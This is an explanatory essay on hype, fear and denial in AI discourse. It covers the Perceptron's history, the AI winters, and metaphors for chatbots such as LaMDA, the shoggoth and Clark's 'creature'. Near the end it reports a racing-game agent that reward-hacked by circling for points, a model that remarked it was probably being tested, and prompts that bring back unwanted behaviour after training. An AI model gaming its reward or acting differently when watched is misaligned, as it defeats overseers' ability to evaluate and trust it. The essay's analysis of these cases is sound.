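# Hype, fear and denial in public talk about AI

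## What hype, fear and denial mean in talk about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do things people do with their minds, such as play chess, translate a letter or write a program. The public has argued about such machines since the 1950s, when the field got its name. When a new system appears, usually some people call it nearly human, some fear that nobody will be able to control it, and some dismiss it as a trick.

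Funding for AI has followed expectations about it. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and an early AI researcher, once expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years, as Markelius, Wright and colleagues (2024) recount in *The mechanisms of AI hype and its planetary and social costs*. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be largely solved within a generation. AI programs then struggled with practical problems and funding became hard to find, which brought on the first of two "AI winters". The second lasted until around 2000.

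Hype, fear and denial are the usual names for three reactions to AI, and people rarely apply them to their own opinions. People call a claim hype when they have already decided that the evidence falls short of it, and they call a doubt denial when they have decided that the evidence is good. Using the words fairly therefore means comparing what someone said with the evidence available at the time, which takes a little knowledge of AI systems.

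### The systems

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many numerical weights adjusted by training, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In each round of training, the program produces an answer, and a procedure measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough rounds, the network may sort photographs or play Go very well, though nobody has written down how. The Perceptron of 1958 was an early and very small example.

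A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, at first to predict what comes next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models.

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that matches people across most mental tasks. This description leaves open which tasks, which people and how close a match, so two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The data scientist Savannah Thais (2024) points out in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that the term has no agreed scientific definition.

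### Hype

Hype means claims about what a technology can do, or will soon do, that go beyond the evidence available at the time. In 2015 Elon Musk called self-driving almost a solved problem, and by Thais's account he has had to qualify such claims repeatedly since. Even if driverless cars worked perfectly today, his 2015 claim would still have been hype, because he lacked the evidence when he made it.

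Thais counts a claim as supported only if the result comes from well-designed research that others can reproduce, holds outside the original experiment, and is described exactly. Her example of inexact description is writing that a model "understands language" because it scored well on a multiple-choice test. That description is hype even if the test result is sound. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) goes further and treats such human-like wording as part of what produces hype, because it creates the misperceptions on which the excitement depends.

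Thais also accepts claims that follow provably from mathematical or statistical theory. Hardly any forecast passes either test. "Human-level AI is five years away" and "human-level AI is fifty years away" both fail. Taken literally, her definition would count almost everything people say about the future of AI as hype, including much of what sceptics say.

In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022) points out the general difficulty that virtually all scientific claims go beyond the existing evidence, because science aims to generalise and predict. She defines hype as inappropriate exaggeration of the benefits of science, and says that "inappropriate" depends on value judgements about what the communication is supposed to achieve and what counts as exaggeration for that audience. Her main case is a 2016 *Washington Post* report on stem-cell treatment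 after strokes. The trial had eighteen patients and tested only whether the treatment was safe. The article disclosed these limits, but its headline described "stunned" researchers and a patient who could walk again, so a reader could still come away with a false belief about the treatment.

Intemann is right that there is no neutral way to measure the gap between a claim and the evidence for it, but people with different values can often agree on whether the gap is wide or narrow. Her restriction of hype to claims about benefits fits AI less well. A warning that a program could seize control of the world's computers is also a claim about what the program can do, and it can go beyond the evidence as easily as an advertisement can.

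Markelius and colleagues use "hype" differently, to mean a worldwide fixation on AI and the investment that comes with it. They leave aside whether the fixation is out of proportion to the technology. By their definition, even calls to slow AI development add to the hype, because they draw more attention to AI. This attention is reasonable to study, and Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, similarly reconstructs how prominent company figures and a media frenzy together drove the excitement over chatbots. But measuring attention cannot show whether a particular claim was exaggerated.

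### Fear

Fear is the expectation that AI will do serious harm. Unlike "hype", the word does not imply a mismatch with the evidence, because a fear can be greater than the evidence supports, in proportion to it or too small. Even writers who want less fear of AI tend to grant that it can be warranted. The Abundance Institute's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* calls the reaction against AI a "technopanic" but concedes that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats".

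Disputes about fear easily become disputes about motive. When industry leaders signed an open letter about AI risk in 2023, the research engineer Dylan Baker called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, from the same year, noted that some of the people raising the loudest alarm, including Musk, were also experienced at selling grand technological promises, but allowed that they might believe what they were saying.

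*Talking existential risk into being*, a study of the argument that AI could cause human extinction, uses the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between a claim's truth, the speaker's truthfulness, and the claim's rightness, meaning whether it is proper to say under shared norms. A salesman may give an accurate warning for bad reasons, and a frightened researcher may be sincere but wrong. Baker's remark concerns truthfulness, so judging whether the danger is real takes other evidence.

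### Four things that get called denial

Capability denial means rejecting good evidence of what AI systems can do. A hypothetical speaker in 2026 might say, "Chatbots can't write a working program," which anyone can check and find false. The second International AI Safety Report, which barnoldlaw (2026) quotes in *AI Safety*, found in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. But rejecting a claimed ability is denial only if the evidence for it is good, and for some products on sale the evidence is very poor.

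Someone who says "I don't think AI will replace radiologists in the next ten years" is doubting a forecast, which is different from denial. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading figure in neural networks, once said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Anyone who disagreed at the time was rejecting a prediction that no experiment had yet settled.

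Someone may also accept both the abilities and the forecasts but doubt the danger, expecting that AI will get very good and that people will keep it under control, as they do with aircraft. This doubt has some scholarly support. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and found bold claims that often lacked support. Their finding weakens the published case for alarm, but showing that the systems are safe would require separate evidence.

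Another response is refusal, as when a teacher says, "I know it can write a decent essay, and I won't have it in my course." People can refuse AI without making any claim about what it can do. Monett, Brown and fellow academics reject the idea that universities "must embrace the future" as the AI industry presents it. In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) treats not deploying a system as an ordinary but rather neglected option in technology policy.

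People often confuse hype, fear and denial. In *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk*, the blogger Stiefel describes how the journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into those who think it "is fake and sucks" and those who think it "is real and dangerous", and calls the argument reductive. The division leaves out some people, such as a teacher who finds chatbots impressive and expects no catastrophe but bans them from class.

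### Criti-hype, the AI effect and framing

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on the hype it attacks and adds to it. The critic accepts a seller's inflated claims about a technology's power and presents them as a warning.

Sharma gives the example of software that is supposed to read people's emotions from their faces. It relies on a uniform link between expression and feeling, which research has repeatedly failed to find. In 2021 the US senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use such software to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. In doing so, he accepted the manufacturers' main selling point, that the software works. Sharma thinks the worry also suggests the wrong remedy. A ban on emotion recognition at protests would leave employers free to use it on job applicants,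 who are harmed because it doesn't work.

Criticism of AI is criti-hype only if it exaggerates what a system can do; otherwise it is simply a warning. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* applies Vinsel's term to newspapers that repeated the dramatic claims of a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, though it agrees that AI is dangerous for other reasons, such as surveillance and data theft. Justifying that charge requires checking whether each of the letter's claims about AI had support.

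The AI effect, which works in the opposite direction, is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it in *Machines Who Think* as a recurring pattern in the field. Chess is the standard example. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics replied that it had searched through moves by brute force and understood nothing. People also came to see reading printed text and recognising speech as ordinary engineering.

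Nobody in that story denied that Deep Blue had won, so this is not capability denial. It isn't always an evasion, either. People in 1960 may have assumed that only a generally intelligent being could play master chess, and Deep Blue showed that the assumption was false. It is then sensible to change one's mind about what chess proves. Changing the test becomes suspicious when the same person does it after every result and never says in advance what would count.

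A frame is a way of presenting a subject that stresses some features and so suggests a judgement. For example, "fails one time in five" and "succeeds four times in five" describe the same test result. In 2017 researchers at the AI company DeepMind described a Go-playing program as "superhuman" and as working "without human knowledge". Thais objects that people who understood the game had built the whole program. "Without human knowledge" had a narrower technical meaning, that the program learned by playing against itself and studied no human games, but a newspaper reader would be unlikely to guess that.

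Calling AI "hype" is also a way of framing it. In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer complain that critics of AI spend their effort showing that products fall short of what was promised, while governments revoke visas because an AI tool flagged something a person said. Governments can use a tool this way even if it is much worse than advertised.

### Four questions, and an invented headline

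We can distinguish hype, fear and denial in a real case by asking what people claimed, what anyone knew at the time, what happened later, and how judgements of the risk changed.

The made-up headline "AI doctor beats hospital physicians, and experts fear for patients" claims that AI can already outperform physicians, but doesn't specify at what task. It also doesn't specify whether the experts fear wrong diagnoses or lost jobs.

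Suppose the maker had given 200 written case summaries to the program and to thirty physicians, with a choice of five diagnoses each, and the program had scored higher. That result would support a claim about the 200 written cases, but not yet one about frightened people who describe their symptoms badly, so "beats hospital physicians" was hype when it appeared. If the test was sound, a surgeon who answered that the program "can't diagnose anything" would also have been wrong.

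Suppose that two years later a hospital trial finds the program reliable on common illnesses and poor on rare ones. The predictions could then be checked, and both sides would have got something right. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the headline writer was well informed, because the trial had not been done when the headline was written.

The hardest question to answer is the last one, whether the headline made patients, doctors or regulators think the program was more dangerous, or less. Angry comments can't answer it, even in large numbers. Surveys before and after the story ran would help, and an experiment that showed different versions of the story to different readers would help more.

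### How the reactions coexist

In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, a column published by the news site Axios on 10 September 2026, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen offered a reason why none of the three reactions had prevailed as evidence came in: AI can disappoint in daily use while the direction it is heading alarms the people closest to it. They sketched a mid-career manager who has little time to experiment, uses AI as a search engine and to tidy emails, and doesn't see what the fuss is about. They also sketched an employee of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, who watches rapidly improving models all day and spends the evenings discussing whether they will cure cancer or destroy humankind.

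The manager and the Anthropic employee are types, and the column cites no survey for its claim that most people find AI only modestly useful. The technical half of the argument has better support. The safety report that barnoldlaw quotes calls the performance of AI systems "jagged": leading models reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. The Irish Examiner, in *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, likewise picked out rapid improvement alongside continuing "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact. The report's coding figure can be read both ways. The manager notices that half an hour of a programmer's work is not much, while the Anthropic employee notices that the figure has more than tripled from under ten minutes a year earlier.

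VandeHei and Allen add that the large AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later models months ahead. This complicates the definition of hype, which depends on the evidence available when a person speaks, because the employee and the manager have different evidence. Her warning may be a fair reading of the evidence she has, but he can't tell it from a sales pitch until the model comes out.

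## The Perceptron, 1958 to 1986

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Office of Naval Research, which paid for his work, announced a machine called the Perceptron to the press in Washington. The machine was still about a year from completion, and reporters saw a simulation of it on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704, a large general-purpose computer. The simulation learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field.

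### How the machine learned

Rosenblatt's team built the first full machine, the Mark I, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. It filled a room and had 400 light sensors in place of a retina, each detecting whether light fell on its own small patch. Random, fixed wiring carried the signals to 512 association units, which fed eight response units whose on or off states were the machine's answer. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, explains that only the last set of connections could change. Each adjustable weight had a dial turned by a small motor.

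A response unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. With three signals v₁, v₂ and v₃, weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and a threshold θ, it switches on when

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ ≥ θ

Suppose the weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.5, and the unit ought to switch on for a certain picture. The picture makes the first and third signals 1 and the second 0. The total is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the unit wrongly stays off. The learning rule that Rosenblatt published in 1960 then changes each weight by

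η × (t − o) × v

where t is the right answer (1 for on, 0 for off), o is the answer the unit gave, v is the signal on that connection, and η is a small step size. If η is 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0) × 1 = 0.1, to 0.3, and the third rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The second stays at 0.4, because its signal was 0 and it played no part in the mistake. The same picture now gives 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which reaches the threshold, and the unit switches on. If a unit switches on when it should stay off, the formula lowers the weights instead, and after a correct answer it leaves them alone.

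Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights solves a task, this procedure will find a solution in a finite number of steps. Marvin Minsky, who became his best-known critic, later said that he hadn't believed this at first, but that it turned out to be mathematically correct. The theorem doesn't apply, however, to tasks that no setting of the weights can solve.

### What the demonstration showed and what the papers reported

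In the experiment the New York Times described, the simulated Perceptron was given 100 squares, each placed at random on the left or the right, and correctly identified the side for 97. Guessing would have got about 50 right. This was a real result, since the program had learned the distinction from examples, but the task was very easy. The Perceptron grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on its retina, so two squares on the left counted as alike because they lit many of the same sensors. According to Olazaran, it could not have distinguished triangles from squares of about the same size if both had appeared at random on either side.

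The Times, as quoted by Olazaran, reported that the Navy had revealed "the embryo of an electronic computer". The Navy expected the computer to one day walk, talk, see, write, "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The report uses "embryo" in its own prose and does not attribute the word to the Navy. The word was also in the headline, which Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* gives as "Embryo of Computer Designed to Read and Grow Wiser". A second Times article, which Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* dates to 13 July, had the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Rosenblatt encouraged such language by saying that the device had learned left from right almost as a child does, a comparison that people now make about chatbots.

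It is less clear who made the prediction about consciousness. The Times sentence attributes it to the Navy, but Popular Science attributes a similar one to Rosenblatt, who reportedly claimed that "it would be possible to build brains" that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious. Calling something possible is a weaker claim than expecting it. The Navy's people may have gone further than Rosenblatt, or the reporter may have presented a possibility as a plan.

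The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) carried the Navy's own account that month. It didn't mention walking, reproduction or consciousness, and it compared the Perceptron's responses with the brain's recognition of shapes rather than with the cells that regulate speech or movement. But it was still hype, because it announced that Rosenblatt had proven the concept of a system that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control", when the evidence was a set of computer simulations. In 1962 Rosenblatt himself listed excessive dependence on outside correction among the Perceptron's problems.

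The New Yorker called the Perceptron "the first serious rival to the human brain ever devised". An Oklahoma newspaper announced a "Frankenstein Monster" designed by the Navy. Rosenblatt later complained that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", though he himself had written in 1959 of a machine "capable of having original ideas". Marshall Yovits, who managed the Navy's funding of the project, told Olazaran that his office welcomed the publicity because a government body needs public support. Some fellow scientists were scornful, and one remembered Rosenblatt as "a press agent's dream".

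Olazaran thinks the usual charge that Rosenblatt oversold his machine is too simple, because Rosenblatt's technical writing was frank about the machine's limits. His 1962 book does list fifteen open problems, and he called two of them, including how to separate a figure from its background, "the most baffling impediments" to further progress. But few people who had read the newspapers in 1958 would have read that book, and admitting the limits there did not correct what he had told reporters.

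### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

By 1961, researchers were already using a small problem called "exclusive-or" to explain what was wrong with the Perceptron. A unit that computes exclusive-or has two inputs and should switch on when exactly one of them is 1. J. K. Hawkins used it as his example in a review that year, eight years before the book that made it famous.

Suppose that a single unit could do it, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. It would have to meet four conditions:

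1. Both inputs are 0 and the unit stays off: 0 < θ.
2. Only the first input is 1 and the unit switches on: w₁ ≥ θ.
3. Only the second input is 1 and the unit switches on: w₂ ≥ θ.
4. Both inputs are 1 and the unit stays off: w₁ + w₂ < θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is greater than zero by the first condition, 2θ is greater than θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. Therefore no weights and threshold satisfy all four conditions, and no amount of training can find them.

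A single unit with weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5 can compute "and", which should switch on only when both inputs are 1. One way round the problem is to add an "and" unit between the inputs and the output. This unit connects to the output with a weight of −2, while each input also connects directly to the output with a weight of 1. The output's threshold is 0.5. One active input gives a total of 1, so the output switches on. Two active inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off.

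Hawkins knew that extra layers could compute any such function, but nobody had a general method for training them. In the example above I chose the middle unit's weights by hand, but that is impossible for a network that has to recognise faces.

### How a theorem became a verdict

Minsky and Rosenblatt had attended the same New York high school, and around 1960 their arguments drew crowds at conferences. Minsky favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers give a machine explicit symbols and rules for handling them. The two camps were competing for similar funding. According to a history column in Communications of the ACM, the Navy funded Rosenblatt's laboratory, while the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research funded Minsky's early work.

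In 1969 Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a study of what such a machine can compute when each association unit is connected to only part of the retina. They proved that a perceptron can't tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even, a problem called parity, unless at least one association unit is connected to every point. Exclusive-or is parity with two points. They also studied connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Two tangled spiral figures can look the same in every small patch even though one is a single line and the other is two, so adding up evidence from small patches doesn't show whether a figure is connected.

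These proofs are correct, and they concern machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert also thought that extending the work to networks with more layers would be "sterile", and they presented this as an intuition that others should test.

Later accounts often lost the distinction. IISc's *The Perceptron* says that the Mark I could never solve exclusive-or and that the critique "triggered the first AI winter". But one of the Mark I's association units could have served as the middle "and" unit if the random wiring happened to suit. The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* reported that a simple perceptron could not compute "x OR y", which a single unit can do with weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5.

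Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examined how the broader reading of *Perceptrons* took hold. In the official version, the book had shown that neural networks were a dead end and that researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran argues that specialists could still interpret the evidence in more than one way, and that the official version prevailed because symbolic AI had become the established approach, with its own funding and authority.

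Papert's recollections are mixed. The Scientist reported that he insisted he and Minsky had only wanted to clarify what neural networks could do. Papert (1988) mocked the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, but he also admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research" and to a worry that neural networks were wasting funds. His motives may help to explain why the book's opinion of larger networks was so discouraging, though they don't affect its proofs.

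### Did the book end the funding?

Two neural network groups turned to other work years before *Perceptrons* came out, so the book alone probably doesn't explain the field's decline. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University tried and failed to train networks with several adjustable layers, and around 1965 it turned to adaptive antennas. At about the same time, the neural network group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute was running out of money. It hired one of Minsky's students to teach it a symbolic programming language and began building a robot.

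However, Minsky had been making many of the same arguments in public since the late 1950s, and Olazaran concludes from interviews with the researchers that these had done damage by the mid-1960s. He treats the book as completing a decline that had already begun. That seems the best reading of the evidence, although it is hard to separate the effect of Minsky's arguments from that of the failed experiments, which supported the same conclusion. Some researchers continued, including Rosenblatt. The first paper in a report he edited (Rosenblatt, 1963) deals with four-layer perceptrons, and he was still working on the problem later in the decade. He died in a sailing accident in 1971.

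An Open University account notes that people often credit the book *Perceptrons* with ending the Perceptron's funding, but that cuts hit almost every part of AI that relied on the US government. Symbolic AI lost money too, which a mathematical result about perceptrons can't explain. Government policy also changed in 1969, when Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment. It required the Defense Department's research agency to favour work with a military purpose over open-ended research.

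### The Lighthill report and the AI winters

Researchers in symbolic AI had also made extravagant promises. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. He denied saying it. Charles Rosen, who worked on the robot featured in the article, thought much of the piece was rubbish but was pleased with the attention it brought.

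In Britain the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field in 1973 and found that it had failed to meet its "grandiose objectives". His main technical objection was combinatorial explosion. A program that considers ten options at each of ten steps has ten billion possible sequences to search, so a method that works on a toy problem may be useless on a real one. John McCarthy, a founder of symbolic AI, opposed him in a televised debate and later wrote that researchers had recognised this problem from the beginning. He was right that the objection wasn't new, but that didn't show researchers had solved the problem. British AI research shrank to a few universities, and large-scale government funding returned only in 1983.

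The term "AI winter" came later, at a 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where researchers who remembered the 1970s warned that enthusiasm was again out of control. By analogy with nuclear winter, they described a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, funders make cuts, and serious research ends. The two main winters are usually dated 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000.

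The historian Thomas Haigh disputes that the first AI winter was a collapse of the whole field. Membership of the main American computing society's AI group almost tripled, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership is a poor measure of research funding, since a field can attract newcomers while its largest laboratories lose grants. But the figures rule out the possibility that nearly everybody gave up on AI. Neural networks fared worse than AI as a whole, and *Neurons Spike Back* (2018) recounts how the symbolic camp long "mocked and ostracized" the people who worked on them.

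### The return of multilayer networks

To train networks with several layers, researchers needed a way to work out how much each middle unit had contributed to a mistake. A hard threshold makes this difficult, because a small change to a weight usually has no effect but occasionally flips the answer. Backpropagation replaces the threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change to a weight makes a small change to the output. It compares the output with the right answer and passes the error back through the network, multiplying it at each step by the weight of the connection and the slope of the unit's curve. The result shows which way to adjust every weight, including those in the middle.

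Others had worked out versions of backpropagation before, but David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986, using exclusive-or as one of their demonstration problems. Backpropagation has no guarantee like Rosenblatt's and can settle on a poor solution, but it worked well enough in practice to bring researchers back. The promises came back too. Pennisi's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* described the dream of a "thinking" computer that would recognise objects, understand speech and learn by example, much as newspapers had in 1958.

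### Who was right

Rosenblatt was right that a machine could learn to recognise things by adjusting weights, and people now use neural networks to identify faces and translate speech, as he predicted. But he was badly wrong about how soon this would happen. In 1958, when his program could tell left from right, he told the Times that instant speech translation was only one more step away, though a difficult one.

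Minsky and Papert were right about the machines they analysed and about doubting that bigger ones of the same kind would help, but their intuition about extra layers was wrong. People who took the book as proof against all neural networks made a worse mistake, because Hawkins had explained in 1961 that additional layers removed the limitation and that the open question was how to train them.

The Frankenstein headline had little to do with the risk that researchers and funders argued about, which was wasted money. Even on that question, the dismissive view went too far. Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had devised a learning rule for single-layer networks in 1960, at about the same time as Rosenblatt. After Widrow's group gave up on larger networks, engineers used the rule to clean up signals on telephone lines. Widrow said that by the late 1980s even the cheapest modems contained, in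 effect, a neural network with one neuron.

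## Chatbots described as children and as aliens

Alan Turing (1950), a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, proposed a learning "child machine" in a paper on whether machines can think. Eight years later, the New York Times called the Perceptron an embryo. People still describe chatbots as children, and they also describe them as aliens. The engineer Blake Lemoine and Geoffrey Hinton have both used both comparisons.

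### Turing's child machine

Turing wanted a program that could pass for a person in a written conversation. To save labour, he suggested writing a much simpler program, one that resembled a child's mind, and then educating it. He doubted that the full program would need more than a billion binary digits of storage, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty programmers working every day for fifty years could produce about 1.1 billion digits, provided they threw nothing away.

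Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would build a child machine, see how well it learned, then change it and try again. Turing likened this to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that may fix it. Part of the teaching would use punishment and reward signals, which would make the machine less or more likely to repeat what it had just done. Turing pointed out that these definitions did not assume that the machine had feelings. He had taught one such machine a few things, but thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

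Turing knew that the comparison between a machine and a child was imperfect. The machine might have no legs, so it couldn't be sent out for coal, and other children would make fun of it at school. He also expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, which is much of what people now mean when they call AI alien. He hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views.

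### Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 Lemoine, who worked in Google's Responsible AI group, announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. *Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) recounts that his job was to check the system for discriminatory or hateful speech. He said that if he hadn't known what it was, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight "that happens to know physics". In a farewell message he called it "a sweet kid" and asked his colleagues to take care of it. Google said that he was mistaken and put him on paid leave, according to Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022). The company later fired him.

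Lemoine's main evidence was a conversation from March 2022, which he edited and released as *Is LaMDA Sentient?*. He wrote in the introduction that LaMDA wanted "to be respected as a person" and had expressed this wish "sometimes prompted and sometimes not". The prompts matter a good deal. At one point Lemoine told the program he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and when he asked whether that was true, it agreed. When a reporter approached the subject differently, LaMDA replied that it did not think of itself as a person. Lemoine attributed this to her having treated it like a robot.

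A simpler explanation for both replies is that LaMDA had learned from an enormous amount of text how conversations tend to continue, and it continued each one in the direction the other speaker had set. NYU Tandon's *Google engineer believed chatbot had become an 8-year-old child* quotes the computer scientist Laura Edelson, who saw little difference between a chatbot that can hold a surface-level conversation about philosophy and one that can do the same about films. This doesn't prove that LaMDA had no experiences, since there is no agreed test for them, but Lemoine was much more confident than his evidence allowed.

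Bory and colleagues point out that a child is expected to grow up, so someone who hears that a chatbot is like an eight-year-old may conclude that human-level AI already exists in an immature form and only needs time. They also think the affair advertised Google's technology, because the program had been good enough to deceive an engineer. That is plausible, but they don't show that it won Google any customers, and Google itself was denying the engineer's claim.

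### Hinton's mother and baby

Hinton reversed the comparison at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, describing AI as the parent and humanity as the infant. He argued that people would not be able to keep a system much cleverer than themselves submissive, and that developers should instead try to give AI "maternal instincts". The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother.

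One example is weak support for a plan. A baby influences its mother because evolution and social pressure have made her care about it, and Hinton said he didn't know how engineers could produce the same result. A caring mother also constantly overrules her baby for its own good, so accepting the comparison means accepting a large loss of control. At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to this framing and said she wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

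Hinton's proposal for motherly machines depends on a forecast that machines will become more intelligent than people, and is unnecessary if that forecast is wrong. If it is right, he has identified a real problem, but the analogy with a mother doesn't solve it.

### The shoggoth and the alien

At the end of December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted a drawing of two shoggoths, the shapeless, many-eyed monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's novella *At the Mountains of Madness*. The first was labelled GPT-3, after OpenAI's 2020 language model. The second was the same monster holding up a small smiley-face mask, and its label added "RLHF", for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely.

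The cartoon became popular among AI researchers because it is partly accurate. Before this further training, a language model will continue a racist rant as readily as a recipe or a sermon. The training changes which continuations are likely but doesn't erase everything the model learned earlier, and users have repeatedly found prompts that bring back unwanted behaviour.

However, the drawing also suggests that a single creature with its own purposes is hiding behind the mask, and the training procedure gives no particular reason to believe that. A model that has learned to continue everybody's writing might be better drawn as a heap of masks. Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI laboratory interviewed for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), described a "cacophony" of millions of personalities that probably had no overarching goal. Lovecraft's monsters are also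 less foreign than "alien" suggests, since their masters bred them as slaves and they could speak only by imitating their masters' voices.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the alien image a wider audience. In a 2023 essay for The Economist he wrote that people had just encountered an alien intelligence here on Earth, and in his book *Nexus* (2024) he proposed reading "AI" as short for "alien intelligence". He meant that AI reaches decisions and creates ideas in ways that people don't. One of his examples is a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators first took the move for a mistake and later admired it.

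The Go example is sound but doesn't carry over easily to chatbots. AlphaGo improved by playing huge numbers of games against itself, which let it depart from human habits, while a language model learns mostly from text people wrote. One of Harari's main proposals was a law requiring AIs to disclose that they are AIs, which is sensible whether or not they resemble aliens.

### Clark's creature and Sacks's reply

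Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and a former technology journalist, gave *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) as a talk at a conference in Berkeley and published it as an essay on 13 October 2025. He recalled that as a child he saw shapes in his dark bedroom, turned on the light and found a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, humanity is that child, but the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". The essay does not use the word "alien".

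Clark said this partly because more computing power had kept producing abilities that surprised him, which made building AI seem to him closer to growing something than to making it. He also cited Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, which had shown more signs of "situational awareness". In some tests it produced remarks that it was probably being tested. Clark compared this to a hammer that comes off the production line and says, "I am a hammer, how interesting!"

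The hammer is a weak comparison because a language model, unlike a hammer, learns from text about language models, and its developers train it to identify itself as one. It is more significant when a model recognises an unannounced test, because tests would be useless if the model behaved well only during them. That problem would exist whether or not the model was aware of anything, and Clark said in his preamble that his fears didn't depend on real self-awareness.

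Later in the talk, Clark relied on it anyway. He said AI systems were becoming "increasingly self-aware" and would therefore "surely" come to think independently about how they might want to be designed. A few sentences later, he said only that he couldn't rule this out. The second claim is reasonable, but the first went beyond his evidence and so was hype by the ordinary definition, even though he meant it as a warning.

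Clark's best argument, about a boat in a video game, doesn't depend on thinking of the boat as a creature. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, described a program that OpenAI had trained to get a high score in a racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the program steered the boat in circles, crashing and catching fire, because it could keep hitting the same targets for points. Its designers had wanted it to win races but had rewarded it for scoring points. Clark sees the same difficulty in training a chatbot to be "helpful", since the reward can only approximate what people want.

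David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, replied to Clark on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture is when a company gets the rules written to suit itself. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

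Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic and Amodei rebutted the accusation, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Amodei pointed out that the California transparency law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

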